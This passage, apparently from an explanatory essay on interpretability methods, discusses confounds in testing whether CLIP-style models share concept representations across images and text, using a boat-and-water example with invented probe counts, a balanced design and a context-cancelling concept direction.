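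Overlap between training and test data can also inflate scores. If a test photograph and its caption were in the pretraining data, training pulled their embeddings together directly, so their similarity partly reflects that specific pair. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. A model trained on the rest was substantially less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. Similar training examples therefore raise the overall score but do not explain the effect of frequency.

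Repeating a test on another model family is a weaker check than it seems, because the two families may have learned from similar data. The four collections that Udandarao and colleagues compared all come from the web, so their concept frequencies are correlated, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97. LAION-400M is also linked to OpenAI's CLIP more directly, because its creators used CLIP to filter the data and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M therefore learned only from pairs that CLIP had scored as reasonable matches, so agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation.

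### Crossing the concept with its context

The best general remedy is to include every combination of concept and context, in equal numbers and in both modalities. For boats and water, the photographs and captions fall into four groups:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | "a boat on a lake" | "a boat on a trailer in a car park" |
| No boat | "an empty lake" | "a lorry in a car park" |

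Suppose there are 200 photographs and 200 captions in each group. A researcher trains a "boat" probe on ordinary web photographs, where boats and water usually appear together, and counts how many items it labels "boat" in each group. The researcher then trains another probe on separate photographs with equal numbers in all four groups. All the counts are invented:

| Items labelled "boat", out of 200 | Boat, water | Boat, no water | No boat, water | No boat, no water |
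|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on photographs | 190 | 120 | 90 | 10 |
| Ordinary probe on captions | 180 | 60 | 130 | 10 |
| Balanced probe on captions | 150 | 140 | 50 | 40 |

The effect of a boat is the average difference it makes with and without water. For the ordinary probe on captions, this is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{180-130}{200}+\frac{60-10}{200}\right)=0.25,$$

and the same calculation for water gives

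$$\frac12\left(\frac{180-60}{200}+\frac{130-10}{200}\right)=0.60.$$

Mentioning water therefore changes the probe's prediction more than twice as often as mentioning a boat. With 200 independent captions per group, the standard error of the boat effect is about 0.03, so sampling error does not explain the result. On photographs, the same probe responds more to boats (0.525) than to water (0.375), so the problem is worse after transfer.

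The probe would have looked much more accurate on an ordinary test set. If 90% of the boat captions in such a set and 10% of the others mention water, the probe gets 84% of the boat captions and 89% of the others right, an average of 86.5%. On the crossed set its accuracy is 62.5%, and it recognises only 30% of the boats away from water.

The balanced probe has a boat effect of 0.50 and a water effect of 0.05 on captions. If a real experiment produced these numbers, they would be good evidence that images and texts share a component specific to boats, at least relative to water. If the balanced probe failed on captions while a probe trained on balanced captions succeeded, the earlier transfer would probably have depended on water.

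The four groups also give a cleaner concept direction. With $m_{11}$ as the average embedding for a boat on water, $m_{10}$ for a boat without water, $m_{01}$ for water without a boat and $m_{00}$ for neither, the direction is

$$v_{\text{boat}}=\tfrac12\left[(m_{11}-m_{01})+(m_{10}-m_{00})\right].$$

Each difference compares scenes with the same context, so the effect of water cancels out. In the example where only water was shared, the cosine between the image and text directions falls from 0.67 to 0.

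Captions need as much care as photographs. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) uses pairs of captions that differ in exactly one concept and counts how often a probe's answer changes to match. It compares the result with that of a classifier that sees only an unordered list of the caption's words. In a check on more natural captions, CLIP's text embeddings kept 87% of this baseline's signal for colour but only 15% for spatial relations. A failure to transfer "left of" from images to texts could therefore come from the text encoder alone, and running this baseline first would reveal that.

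Crossing a concept with one context leaves other contexts uncontrolled. Boats in car parks sit on trailers, which expose the hull and often carry a company's name, so a probe might respond to the trailer or the writing. Using several settings without water, such as beaches, museums and workshops, makes it less likely that a single new shortcut explains the result. The unusual groups also have low PMI by design, so lower accuracy on them is expected in a model like the one Qu and Xie tested. The size of the drop measures how much the concept depends on its usual context.

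### Whether learned statistics are what concepts are made of

One could argue that these statistical effects are not confounds. CLIP learns concepts only from regularities in its data, and people's idea of a boat also involves water. On this view, a system that learns from examples would represent the concept of a boat as a direction that includes some water, and the concept of a dog as a vector close to the average dog photo.

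In language models, linear structure has been linked to co-occurrence in training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied facts such as the link between France and Paris. In two models, a linear representation of a relation consistently formed once its subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 or 2,000 times, depending on the model. The quality of the representation could also be used to predict how often a term had appeared in training. If co-occurrence produces the linear structure that researchers look for, then evidence of co-occurrence isn't enough on its own to rule out a concept.

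A representation learned from data statistics can still be a concept, but the same statistics can support different concepts. The training data contain boats on trailers as well as boats on lakes, and a model could learn from them either a representation that tracks boats or one that tracks water. People may think of water when they hear "boat", but they still call a boat on a trailer a boat, and they don't call an empty lake one. A representation that responds to the empty lake but not to the boat on the trailer has a different meaning from the word "boat".

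A direction that mixes boats with water may work very well for sorting holiday photographs, but an auditor can't use it to find out whether a classifier recognises boats or merely reacts to water.
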